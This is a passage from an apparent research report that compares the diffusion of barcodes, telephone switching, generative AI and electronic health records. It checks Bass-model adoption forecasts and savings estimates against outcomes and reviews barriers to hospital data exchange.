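Basker and Simcoe tested whether each side of the system encouraged the other. They linked the council's registration files to Census Bureau records on about 779,300 manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1992. Outside the grocery trade they had no data on which shops owned scanners, so they used an indirect measure. For each firm, they calculated how many manufacturers in other industries that sold through the same kinds of shop had already registered, giving more weight to larger employers. For a fruit canner, these include salad dressing makers and magazine publishers, because grocers sell both. As more of these firms registered, grocers had more reason to buy scanners, and a canner had more to gain from a code.

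In an average year, 0.34 percent of the remaining firms registered. When the measure was one standard deviation higher, about 12 percentage points, the rate was about twice as high, at 0.67 percent. Controlling for industry reduced the estimate by about 30 percent. Registrations by firms in the same postal area made no difference, which counts against manufacturers simply copying their neighbours.

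Basker and Simcoe compared each manufacturer that registered for a barcode with an unregistered one of similar age, size and earlier growth. Registration was associated with 13 percent more employment and 10 percent more revenue. About ten percentage points of the employment gain came in the first year, too fast to be explained by a gradual improvement in production. Basker and Simcoe think that having a code let manufacturers supply large retailers, but they consider it equally likely that a new order from a retailer prompted the registration. The gains were larger where more firms in the same retail channels had registered. The data show only when a firm bought its number, not when it began to print codes.

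Manufacturers' productivity did not measurably change, but shops became more productive. An earlier study by Basker found that labour productivity in grocery stores rose by about 4.5 percent in the first years after they installed scanners, and that the gain was larger in stores with more packaged goods. Fresh produce rarely had barcodes then, so this is evidence that missing barcodes limited the gains from scanners.

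Some of the barcode's largest effects were on product variety rather than checkout speed. After registering for barcodes, a manufacturer was 4.5 percentage points more likely to apply for a new trademark in a given year, compared with an average of 1.6 percent across all firms. Ten years later, the difference had reached 13 points. Shops that could track stock cheaply could carry more varieties, which gave manufacturers a reason to create them. A 1974 forecast based on the cost of cashiers' time would have missed this effect.

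Large retailers spread the barcode beyond groceries. From 1983 Kmart required its clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item, and Walmart did the same from 1987. Few makers of clothing, furniture and textiles had registered for barcodes in the 1970s, but more began to in the early 1980s. By 1992 nearly 10 percent of manufacturers in the top quarter by revenue had registered, compared with less than 2 percent in the bottom half.

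Measured adoption depends considerably on whether one counts firms or workers. In food manufacturing, the share of firms with a code rose from 5 percent in 1975 to about 20 percent in 1992, but the 5 percent that had one in 1975 already employed about 60 percent of the industry's workers. Similarly, the share of hospitals that have joined up their records could differ from the share of patients those hospitals treat.

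### What each user has to work out

Computers had no single shared code, as barcodes did, that would make them useful to everyone. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, argue that technical progress rarely makes an invention economically important without co-invention by its users. Because co-invention is often complex and its results are uncertain, it can hold back a technology that is improving quickly.

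Bresnahan told Stanford News in 1996 that computers would take even longer than electric motors to find their most productive uses, because office work varies more than factory work. He said that making aeroplanes and making bicycles have more in common than Walmart and Stanford University do. Factory owners could also copy a good layout. Henry Ford publicised the engineering of the assembly line, and David and Wright note that it spread rapidly in the 1920s. One hospital's method for reconciling two laboratory systems is much less useful to a hospital with different systems. A common format helps partly by making such methods transferable.

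### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

The American telephone company AT&T had capital, technical knowledge and enormous scale, and it made its own equipment, so it lacked most of the usual reasons for delay. Yet *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) shows that the company took most of a century to automate the work of connecting calls. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T opened its first dial service in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service covered 32 percent of its network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last manual exchange, on an island off California, closed in 1978.

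Part of the early delay was technical. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment did not give better service than operators or save much money, and the equipment took more than another decade to match them. But operators also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped confused callers. To replace operators, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, buildings and accounts, get regulators to approve new prices, and teach the public to dial.

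One of these obstacles was a format problem. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T assigned letters of the alphabet to the numbers on the dial so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been feasible without this change.

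Market size explains most of the remaining delay. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion possible connections. Manual switching was therefore a crisis in big cities but a minor problem in small towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some automatic service, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller ones. A small council considering linking its records faces a similar calculation, because the set-up work shrinks much less with council size than the number of people it could help.

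AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so its history may be unusual. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation gave it reasons to invest in equipment, and that Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took about as long to automate. Britain did so between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991.

They also mention the US Internal Revenue Service, which needed a new system for identifying taxpayers when it replaced manual processing of tax returns with computers in the 1960s. Solving this data problem would not have been enough, because the agency also had to move work from local branches to central offices and reorganise itself around the new process.

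### Which delays came from data

Data and standards caused little of the delay in these histories. Factory owners waited for old buildings to wear out, for cheaper power and for engineers who knew the new layouts. AT&T waited for better switches, then for the rest of its business to adapt, and then for small markets to become worth automating. The format problem could have blocked AT&T's whole project, but putting letters on the dial solved it.

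The barcode is the exception, and it gives a rough estimate of how long a voluntary standard takes to reach nearly everything it was meant for. Its founders conceived the idea in 1969, and by 1980, about eleven years later, codes covered more than 90 percent of grocery products. Conditions were favourable because registration was cheap, and manufacturers and retailers both expected competing symbols to leave them worse off. A number that identifies a tin of soup is also far simpler than a record of a person's income or illness, and no privacy law limits who may read it. A voluntary standard for public records would therefore probably take longer, although a government can impose a standard, as Kmart did on its suppliers.

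Sharing data between agencies, like adopting barcodes, can require one organisation to do work that benefits another. In the Dutch case, the UWV would do some of the work of sharing income data that would help the SVB find pensioners. An agency has less reason to take part than a food manufacturer if it has no prospect of new orders.

The comparison is weakest on two points. First, none of these technologies faced a legal access barrier like the one in the Dutch case. The closest was AT&T's need for approval of its prices, so the history offers almost no guide to how long such barriers last. Second, a scanner in 1975 could not read a package without a barcode, whereas AI may be able to prepare some of its own data, as discussed earlier, and so shorten the wait for a common standard.

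### Three years of chatbots

Individuals have taken up generative AI much faster than factories took up motors. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 38 percent of those with jobs used chatbots for tasks at work. eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that use among all adults in the same survey was 49 percent, up from 33 percent in 2024. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, based on a survey around the turn of 2026, found that 64 percent had used any AI tools in the past month. By its comparison, AI spread about twice as fast as television in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones in the 1990s.

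Gallup has the longest data series on AI use at work. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that the share of employees who use AI in their jobs rose from 21 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in February 2026. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, it would take about nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, compared with nearly thirty for electric motors in factories.

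The comparison overstates AI adoption relative to electricity, because the figures for motors measure the share of work done by electricity, while Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at all. By Gallup's measure, a factory that ran one machine in twenty on electricity would count as a user. Only 13 percent of employees in the Gallup poll used AI daily. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, 23 percent in November 2025, from a much smaller survey.

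Even with that allowance, the gap is large, and the histories help explain it. A chatbot runs on a phone or computer that its user already owns. It needs no new building, no agreed code and no partner who has to adopt it first, and a person can learn to use it in an afternoon. Most of this use involves general assistants, so its speed is a poor guide to how quickly uses that depend on linked records will spread. It is also weak evidence that data readiness is what slows those uses, because individuals avoid the reorganisation as well as the data problems. Judging whether hospitals have moved as quickly as their staff would require the hospitals' own adoption records.

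### Technologies with a history

These studies were written after the technologies had succeeded. Economists rarely write histories of technologies that stalled at 5 percent of their market, so the histories of motors, barcodes and telephones show only how long successful technologies took to spread. They cannot show how likely a use of AI that relies on linked records is to spread, or where it might stop.

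The cases are also selected for being slow. David set out to explain a delay, and Feigenbaum and Gross call AT&T a cautionary tale in their subtitle. They acknowledge that hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly, because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. The cross-country studies avoid some of this problem by covering many technologies, but the shortening of lags they report may also be partly due to selection, because a recent invention that has reached few countries is less likely to have enough data to be included.

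The more serious gap for data readiness is that almost none of this work compares similar users whose data differed. Basker's study of grocery stores comes closest. Stores with more barcoded goods gained more from the same scanners. Factories adopting electricity had no records to combine, and AT&T already controlled its own records.

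## Forecasts of electronic health records, checked against what happened

In 2005 and 2006, several researchers forecast how electronic health records (EHRs) would spread and what they would save, and enough time has passed to compare the forecasts with the results. Because they were made in advance, these forecasts avoid the hindsight in the histories of motors and barcodes. EHRs also matter here because the first part of data readiness is having the data in digital form, and a clinic that keeps its notes on paper lacks this.

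In 1991 the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called for paperless health records within ten years. That deadline passed, and in April 2004 President George W. Bush set another for 2014. Around 2004, fewer than 18 percent of doctors used electronic health records (EHRs) in their offices. Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006) asked whether universal adoption by 2014 was realistic in *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*. They studied practices with ten or fewer doctors, which employed nearly 60 percent of physicians and which they expected to adopt EHRs last.

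### How the Bass model works

Ford and colleagues used the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of household goods. It treats adoption as partly contagious. Marketing Engineering's *The Bass Model* recommends it for new products that have no close competitor. If F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, the fraction of the remaining people who adopt in a given year is

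p + q × F

The coefficient p stands for external influence, such as advertising or official pressure, which works the same however many people have already adopted. The coefficient q stands for imitation, the influence of colleagues and neighbours who already have the product, so its effect grows with F. Multiplying by the share who have not yet adopted gives the yearly growth:

growth = (p + qF)(1 − F)

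If p is 0.01 and q is 0.3, about 1 percent of people adopt each year at the start. Once half have adopted, 16 percent of the remaining half adopt each year, which adds 8 percentage points. Growth then slows because fewer people are left to adopt.

Growth peaks at ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. In the example this is year 11, when 48 percent of eventual adopters have the product. Ford and colleagues call this the tipping point, where diffusion sustains itself. The name is slightly misleading, since imitation drives most of the growth long before that year and growth slows afterward. When q is much larger than p, the S-curve is very close to the logistic curve with slope q. When p is larger than q, adoption starts fast and tapers off.

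The model has worked well in business. The satellite broadcaster DirecTV used it in 1992, before launching, and *The Bass Model In Action* reports that the forecast compared favourably with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. DirecTV based the forecast on a survey of prospective customers and the histories of similar services.

### Three yearly estimates

Ford and colleagues had data for only three years. They used one survey for 2001, one for 2002 and four for 2003, which together put adoption in small practices at 18.3 percent. They used a spreadsheet to find values of the two coefficients, p and q, that brought the curve within half a point of each year's figure. Fitting two coefficients to three points could hardly test whether the curve had the right shape. To show the uncertainty, they repeated the fit with the survey figures raised and lowered by one standard deviation.

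The three scenarios forecast that adoption would level off around 2024, at 95 percent in the fastest, 90 percent in the middle one and 87 percent in the slowest, so the 2014 goal was out of reach. Nextgov's *Study* (2006) reported the result under a headline saying that adoption would miss the goal. A logistic curve through 18 percent in 2003 and 90 percent in 2024 passes through 61 percent in 2014, so the middle scenario implies that roughly 60 percent of doctors in small practices would have EHRs that year. The other two scenarios imply about 55 and 70 percent.

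Imitation was weaker for EHRs than for earlier medical equipment such as ultrasound (q = 0.51) and mammography (q = 0.74). Raising q looked more effective than raising p, so Ford and colleagues recommended working through doctors' professional networks, with EHR training in medical schools and one-to-one visits to practices. They doubted that mandates or bonus payments would be enough, because American doctors tended to resent outside control.

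They warned that external pressure might make adoption jump instead of following the smooth curve in their forecast. They also said the surveys had probably overstated use, because enthusiasts were more likely to reply and some doctors might have counted billing or scheduling software as an EHR.

Three years later, Ford and other colleagues repeated the analysis with a few more years of data, using 13 studies from 2001 to 2008. *Forecasting the Use of Electronic Health Records* (Blavin and Buntin, 2013) reports their new forecast that 47 percent of doctors in small practices would use electronic health records by 2014. This was more than ten percentage points lower than the earlier forecast.

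### What counts as an electronic record

Checking these forecasts requires a definition of an electronic health record (EHR), and the official definition changed twice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which Bush's 2004 order created, explains the changes in *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). "Any EHR" means a record system that is at least partly electronic and does more than billing. A "basic" EHR handles a fixed list of tasks, including clinical notes, prescriptions and test results. A "certified" EHR meets federal requirements.

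| | 2008 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, any EHR | 42% | 83% | 95% |
| Physicians, basic EHR | 17% | 51% | no longer tracked |
| Physicians, certified EHR | not yet tracked | 74% | 91% |
| Hospitals, basic EHR | 9% | 76% | no longer tracked |
| Hospitals, certified EHR | not yet tracked | 97% | over 99% |

In 2014, anyone could truthfully have put physicians' adoption at 51, 74 or 83 percent. The gap for hospitals partly reflects the difference between owning software and using it. Health Data Management's *ONC: 76% of Acute Care Hospitals Have Basic EHR System* reports that 97 percent of acute care hospitals possessed certified technology that year. The 76 percent were hospitals with the basic functions in use, of which there are ten, according to ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). (ASTP is a later name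 for the ONC.)

A chart in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) shows a surge in EHR adoption that did not happen, because it combines two definitions. The chart is meant to show the share of hospitals and physicians with a certified EHR from 2008 to 2024, but the figures up to 2014 are for basic EHRs. Hospitals rise from 9 percent in 2008 to 76 percent in 2014 and 99 percent in 2024, and physicians rise from 17 to 91 percent over the whole period. Physicians appear to jump from 51 to 77 percent between 2014 and 2016, but the share with a certified EHR rose only from 74 to 77 percent. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the chart would mistake the change of definition for a burst of adoption.

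### How the forecasts did

Blavin and Buntin collected or made several forecasts of electronic health record adoption for 2014. Two came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress. In 2009 it forecast adoption with and without the subsidies lawmakers were then introducing.

| Forecast for 2014 | Who it covers | Share with an EHR |
|---|---|---|
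| Ford and colleagues, 2006 | Small practices | about 60% (implied) |
| Ford and other colleagues, 2009 | Small practices | 47% |
| CBO, 2009, without subsidies | Physicians | 40% |
| CBO, 2009, with subsidies | Physicians | 85% |
| Expert panel, November 2010 | Office-based physicians, basic EHR | about 52% |

The surveys behind the two Ford forecasts let doctors decide what counted as an EHR, so the fairest comparison is with the 83 percent of doctors who had any EHR. That figure covers practices of all sizes, and EHRs were more common in larger ones. In 2008, 48 percent of primary care doctors in larger practices had at least a basic EHR, compared with 15 percent in small ones. Healthcare Dive reports that certified systems were still more common in large practices than among solo doctors in 2014.

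But practice size cannot explain the whole difference. If 60 percent of doctors still worked in small practices and all the others had an EHR, about 70 percent of doctors in small practices must have had one for the total to reach 83 percent. Both forecasts were therefore too low, the later one by more than 20 points.

Ford and colleagues did much better on 2024. That year 95 percent of doctors had an EHR and 91 percent had a certified one, within the range forecast 18 years earlier. They were also right that the country would miss universal adoption in 2014, when one doctor in six had no EHR and half lacked a basic one. The 2024 result is less impressive than it looks, because almost any S-curve for a useful product with no rival eventually levels off near 90 percent. The forecast was least accurate in the middle of the period, where the curve's slope matters most.

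CBO's forecast with subsidies, 85 percent, was too high compared with the 74 percent of doctors who had a certified EHR or the 51 percent who had a basic one. It was close to the 83 percent who had any EHR, but CBO probably had a fuller system in mind. Its forecast for 2014 without subsidies was 40 percent, below the 42 percent of doctors who already had some kind of EHR in 2008.

The most accurate forecast came from the expert panel. Blavin and Buntin brought together 18 people from the health technology industry, medicine, research and government for two days. The experts gave anonymous estimates, discussed the combined results and then estimated again. They gave separate figures for primary care doctors in small practices, those in larger practices, and other specialists. Weighting the figures for basic EHRs by the number of doctors in each group gives 52 percent for 2014. The actual share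 was 50.5 percent.

The panel had several advantages. It forecast four years ahead rather than eight, knew about the subsidies, and used a definition the government was already using to measure adoption. Its forecast was less accurate for 2015. The same calculation gives 60 percent for that year, but only 54 percent of doctors had a basic EHR. Individual experts' estimates for small practices in 2014 ranged from 15 to 80 percent, so one expert chosen at random could have been badly wrong.

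### What the subsidies changed

The leap Ford and colleagues had warned about came from the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) of 2009. Congress offered doctors and hospitals extra Medicare and Medicaid payments from 2011 if they made "meaningful use" of certified EHRs. The first stage required them to meet 15 core objectives and five more from a list of ten. KFF Health News' *Obama's Health IT Leader Says Doctors Will Embrace Change* describes the penalties that would follow, including lower Medicare payments for those still using paper.

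The payments were close to the cost of the systems. A doctor could receive up to about $44,000 through Medicare, and CBO had estimated the cost of adopting an EHR at $25,000 to $45,000 per physician. Hospitals received about $21 billion, or roughly $5 million for each eligible hospital, compared with an estimated cost of $3 million to $9 million.

Only short-term acute care hospitals could receive hospital payments, which created a natural experiment. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, yearly growth in adoption rose from 3.2 percentage points before the payments began to 14.2 points afterwards among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones.

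The ineligible hospitals show how much growth in EHR adoption might have increased without payments. Their yearly growth rose by 3.2 percentage points, while eligible hospitals' rose by 11. The difference of nearly 8 points a year is the estimated effect of the subsidies. Over five years, it adds up to about 39 points, or some 1,660 hospitals. By this estimate, the government paid about $13 million for each additional hospital with an EHR, because much of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted one anyway.

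The comparison assumes that without payments both groups would have sped up by the same number of points, but on an S-curve a group that is further along speeds up more. Ineligible hospitals had barely started, so they may understate how fast adoption would have grown at eligible hospitals without payments. As a rough check, a logistic curve drawn through the hospital figures for basic EHRs in 2008 and 2010, which were 9 and 16 percent, reaches 41 percent in 2014, when the actual figure was 76 percent. The 35-point gap is close to what Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate implies, so the finding that subsidies greatly sped up hospital adoption looks sound.

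The evidence that the subsidies worked is weaker for doctors. An earlier edition of the ONC's physician series (2016) puts adoption of basic EHRs at 10.5 percent in 2006 and 16.9 percent in 2008. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 51 percent in 2014, which matches the actual share even though the curve assumes no subsidies. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, and adoption might have slowed without the money, as Ford's 2009 analysis suggested was already happening. But the rise in doctors' adoption after 2009 does not by itself show that the payments worked.

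Adoption can stall partway up the curve, as it did in Germany. *Diffusion dynamics of electronic health records* (2019), which fits Bass models to hospitals in Germany and the United States, finds that German adoption of basic EHRs stagnated at about 50 percent from 2011. The imitation coefficient, q, was much higher in the United States, which the study attributes to direct government support. It suggests interpreting q as a response to incentives and regulation more than to word of mouth. That interpretation undermines the reasoning behind the 2006 advice to raise q by working through doctors' networks. A coefficient estimated from past adoption can combine the effects of several causes, some of which a government can change quickly.

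The speed of the change is the most useful part for forecasting data readiness. After decades of missed targets, the share of American hospitals with basic EHRs rose from 16 to 76 percent in four years. Most hospitals without digital records adopted them once someone else paid, though the lack of such records had seemed a fixed feature of American medicine. The money paid for digital records, but not ones that hospitals could easily exchange.

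### The same method applied to patients

Eric Ford used the Bass model again in *Personal Health Record Use in the United States* (Ford, Hesse and Huerta, 2016), this time for personal health records, which let patients see their own information online and contact their doctors. Ford, Hesse and Huerta used a national survey of adults to count people who had gone online in the past year both to track their health information and to communicate with a doctor. The share was 5 percent in 2008, 10 percent in 2011 and 17 percent in 2013. From those three points they forecast that use would exceed 75 percent by 2020, and they concluded that the government's targets were lower than the level use would reach without any programme.

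The 75 percent forecast does not follow from the coefficients in the paper. In the Bass formula, those coefficients reproduce the fitted values for 2008 to 2013 almost exactly, but for 2020 they give about 59 percent if the product first appeared in 2001, 52 percent if in 2004, and 39 percent if in 2007. Ford, Hesse and Huerta tested all three dates because experts disagreed about when the first real personal health record had come out. The choice of date changes the forecast by up to 20 points, though it has nothing to do with how patients behave.

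In 2020 the ONC used the same survey and found that nearly 40 percent of adults had opened an online medical record or patient portal in the past year. Opening a record once is less demanding than using the internet for both purposes, so the forecast of 75 percent was far too high. The lowest of the three curves came closest, although it fitted the early data worst.

The ONC also found that only about 60 percent of adults had been offered access to such a record. Patients cannot open a record that their doctor or insurer has not made available, so use could not have reached 75 percent that year, however keen they were. The model had assumed that everyone would eventually adopt. Three early points on an S-curve give little information about its ceiling, and in this case the providers who held the data determined that ceiling.

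Ford's method underestimated the figure for doctors and overestimated it for patients. The model left out Congress, which changed the result for doctors by paying for the records, and health care providers, who changed the result for patients by deciding who could see them.

### Eighty-one billion dollars a year

In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, estimated that widespread adoption of electronic health records by hospitals and doctors could cut American health spending by as much as $81 billion a year and improve patients' health. According to *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012), the RAND team took results from earlier studies of how electronic records affected the use of medical services, extrapolated them to the whole country and subtracted the cost of adoption. The team projected that yearly savings would reach $77.4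 billion after fifteen years if 90 percent of hospitals adopted the records.

The earlier studies provided little evidence for such a number. A 2006 review of 257 studies found only ten on the use of services. Eight of these showed significant reductions of 8.5 to 24 percent, mainly in laboratory tests and scans. Fifteen studies had some data on costs, but none gave a reliable estimate of savings. A hospital that orders fewer blood tests still pays for its laboratory, so a drop in testing may save much less than the price of the tests.

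Jaan Sidorov, a medical director at a health plan that had adopted electronic records early, objected in 2006 that the RAND researchers seemed to expect the software to replace all of a doctor's clerical staff, whereas practices tended to give those staff other work. He also objected that they counted on fewer duplicate tests, although an electronic record could just as easily help a doctor justify ordering more.

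Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones of RAND revisited the forecast in 2013. They wrote that the evidence on efficiency and safety was mixed, and that yearly health spending had risen by about $800 billion since the original study. They said the results were disappointing because adoption had been slow, providers had chosen systems that were hard to use and did not exchange data, and providers had not reorganised care around those systems. They still believed the savings were possible if those things changed.

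Rising spending does not refute the forecast, since costs might have grown even faster without electronic records. The forecast is hard to refute at all, because Hillestad and colleagues estimated what EHRs *could* save under favourable conditions. But the first of the three excuses, low adoption, no longer holds. Hospitals and physicians have both passed 90 percent adoption by any official measure. Most remaining complaints are about the other two. Patel and colleagues present a 2024 survey of family doctors in which only 23 percent were free of substantial burdens from insurers' approval procedures, writing up notes after hours, and tracking down information from other organisations.

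### Where costs fell and where they rose

Dranove and colleagues tested whether electronic records saved hospitals money. They compared each hospital's operating costs before and after adoption, using data from 1996 to 2009 and controlling for other changes. They mainly wanted to know whether the effect depended on location, so they also measured how intensively local industry used information technology. A hospital in an IT-rich area can more easily hire people who know how to install such a system and adapt work to it. Earlier users of computers also had to do this co-invention.

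On average, adoption did not reduce costs significantly, and in many versions of the analysis costs rose. In IT-rich areas, however, costs were 3.4 percent lower from the third year after a hospital adopted a basic system and 2.2 percent lower for an advanced one, though the second result was only marginally significant. In other areas, costs rose by up to 4 percent and were still higher after six years.

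"Basic" here refers to older components, such as a database that gathers each patient's test results, not to the ONC's definition. By 2009, 75 to 85 percent of hospitals had such components. Fewer than 25 percent had the advanced systems, in which doctors enter orders and notes themselves.

Spread over ten years, the cost of an electronic record is about 1 percent of a provider's total costs, so the purchase price cannot explain a 4 percent rise. The rest presumably came from disrupted work and the extra staff needed to cope with it. In the J-curve described earlier, a dip like this comes before a gain. But the gain does not always come, since hospitals in less favourable places in the study were still paying more after six years.

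Hospitals with little software experience had a larger initial rise in costs from advanced systems, but they caught up with experienced ones within three years. The advantage of being in an IT-rich area lasted, and part of it came from other hospitals nearby. Where those hospitals employed many health IT workers, costs fell by 4.1 percent after a hospital adopted basic systems. IT workers in other industries made no comparable difference, so knowledge of hospitals seems to have mattered as much as knowledge of computers.

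Hospitals chose when to adopt, so the study is not an experiment. Its conclusion depends on costs at adopters in IT-rich areas not already following a different trend from costs at adopters elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues checked this using factors that made adoption more likely without directly affecting costs, such as distance to a software vendor, and the results held. The data end before the HITECH payments began, so they cover hospitals that wanted electronic records enough to buy them without that subsidy. Hospitals that adopted later for the subsidy may have been less prepared. The study also does not cover quality of care, although earlier research had found the clinical benefits to be small on average.

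### Why benefits were harder to forecast

Savings of 3.4 percent are close to what Hillestad and colleagues had expected. Their forecast of $81 billion was just under 3 percent of American health spending, which was approaching $3 trillion a year when Dranove and colleagues were writing. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because hospital operating costs are only part of health spending, but the RAND forecast was reasonable for a well-placed hospital. RAND's mistake was to apply the results of such hospitals to the whole country.

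If costs fall by 3.4 percent in IT-rich areas and rise by 2 percent elsewhere, 37 percent of hospital spending must be in IT-rich areas for the country to break even. If costs rise by 4 percent elsewhere, the share must be 54 percent. Whether electronic records saved the country money therefore depended on how hospital spending was distributed between these areas, which the early studies of individual sites could not show.

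Adoption was easier to forecast than benefits. It stays between 0 and 100 percent and rarely falls, so each year's figure limits the next. The government also counted it every year or two, which let forecasters correct themselves. Even so, the forecasts for 2014 ranged from 40 to 85 percent, and the best one came from people who knew the policy, how adoption was defined, and the latest data. Forecasting benefits required estimating adoption and then multiplying it by other uncertain quantities: how much each user gains, how many users resemble the ones in the studies, and whether saved time turns into saved money. An error in any of them carries through to the total.

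Estimates of AI's effect on public services have the same problem when they rely on early trials. The first hospitals and agencies to report results tend to have good data and capable staff, so their results are a poor guide to the average institution, though a fair one to what AI can do under those conditions.

In 2017, Adler-Milstein also told reporters that the EHR subsidies might not feel like money well spent yet, but would in a decade, as people worked to improve the systems. That forecast can be checked in 2027.

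## Why digital health records still do not move freely

By 2014 most American hospitals had a basic EHR, but few could use each other's records. ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) gives the share of non-federal acute care hospitals that do each of four things: send summaries of patients' care to outside providers, receive them, search for information elsewhere, and integrate what arrives. Integrating means that the hospital's software files the information without anyone retyping it.

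| | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 78% | 89% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive | 56% | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| Find | 48% | 65% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate | 40% | 62% | 78% | 79% |
| All four | 23% | 46% | 70% | 76% |

Hospitals took eleven years to go from 23 to 76 percent on the combined measure of record exchange. Their adoption of basic electronic health records had risen about as much in four years once federal subsidies began. Those subsidies did much less for exchange. To qualify, a hospital had to test at least once whether its software could exchange clinical information. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2014) point out in *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos* that a test with fictional patient data would have counted.

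Integration now limits the combined figure, because a hospital must do all four activities to count. Integration rose from 41 percent of hospitals in 2016 to 79 percent in 2022 and has not grown since, while the other three activities have. The combined figure can therefore gain only three more points until integration rises again. A logistic curve through the combined figures for 2014 and 2018, with a ceiling of 100 percent, would have reached 84 percent by 2025. The current plateau may not last, because integration also stalled at around 40 percent from 2014 to 2016 and then rose by 12 points in a year.

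### How often, and with whom

A hospital counts in this series if it does each activity at least sometimes, by at least one electronic method, with anyone outside its own hospital system. A stricter measure from ONC includes only hospitals that often send, receive and find information and routinely integrate it. By that measure, 28 percent of hospitals exchanged records in 2018, 29 percent in 2021 and 43 percent in 2023. The looser measure rose by 16 points between 2018 and 2021, so most of the hospitals that started exchanging records in those years did so only occasionally. Regular use grew later, as it did among the Welsh councils.

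Many hospitals also exchange records with only some outside providers. In 2023, 84 percent often sent records electronically, but only 42 percent sent care summaries to most or all outside hospitals, and 38 percent to most or all outside clinics. About one in six sent them to most long-term care and rehabilitation providers, and a similar share sent them to most mental health providers. ONC thinks this is partly because those providers have limited ability to exchange data.

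Clinicians may not use outside information even when they have it. In 71 percent of hospitals, clinicians routinely had the outside information they needed available electronically while treating patients, but only 42 percent of hospitals reported that clinicians often used it. Hospitals have also adopted new ways to send records without giving up mail and fax. Patel and colleagues show that the share of hospitals sending records through national networks rose from 35 percent in 2018 to 75 percent in 2025, while the share using mail or fax went from 71 to 73 percent.

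These figures come from whoever knows most about each hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer. In 2023, 58 percent of hospitals responded, and ONC weighted their answers to account for those that didn't.

### What doctors see

Doctors describe a much less connected system. In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, Everson, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 8,122 family physicians from November 2023 to October 2024, using a questionnaire that physicians must complete to renew their certification. Earlier interviews with doctors had suggested that, ideally, outside information would arrive in the EHR automatically, and doctors could easily find it and reconcile it with their own records.

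Half the doctors surveyed were asked about and answered questions on specific types of data, such as medications. Of these doctors, 32 percent often received medication information automatically. Of those who did, 67 percent often found it easily, and 62 percent of that group could also easily reconcile it with the information they already had. Multiplying the three shares gives 13 percent of doctors with ideal exchange of medication data.

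The figure was 17 percent for immunisations, where standards are simpler and public health agencies coordinate the data, and 8 percent for test results from outside hospitals. These numbers differ from the hospital series partly because Everson and colleagues counted only doctors who answered "often" at every step. Between 40 and 45 percent of doctors, depending on the type of data, experienced every step at least sometimes.

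Everson and colleagues simulated what would happen if the share of doctors receiving medication data automatically rose by 20 percentage points. If the later steps stayed as they were, the share with ideal exchange would rise only from 13 to 14 percent. If the newly connected doctors found and reconciled data as successfully as those already connected, it would reach 21 percent. Improving all three steps by 20 points would bring it to between 28 and 37 percent. The simulations are meant as illustrations, but they show the weak-link problem again, since improving one step helps little if the later steps stay the same.

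For written documents, more of the loss happens at the first step, when doctors should receive them. Only 19 percent of doctors often received notes from independent practices automatically. Of those who received them and could easily find them, 88 percent could also easily find the information they wanted inside. An AI tool that searches documents might help a doctor whose software files notes in the wrong place, but it would do little for the four in five doctors who do not often receive such notes automatically.

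### Custom connections and mismatched formats

Patel and colleagues report which obstacles to exchange hospitals called major or minor. Three of the seven concern formats and identification.

| Barrier | Major, 2023 | Major, 2025 | Major or minor, 2023 | Major or minor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom interfaces needed | 43% | 39% | 86% | 86% |
| Data not in the requested format | 41% | 25% | 84% | 77% |
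| Difficulty matching patients | 31% | 19% | 72% | 81% |

Hospitals became less likely to call each of the seven barriers a major problem, which Patel and colleagues treat as progress. But many had only downgraded a barrier from major to minor, and more hospitals reported some difficulty matching patients in 2025 than in 2023. This may be because hospitals that exchange more records encounter more that they cannot match.

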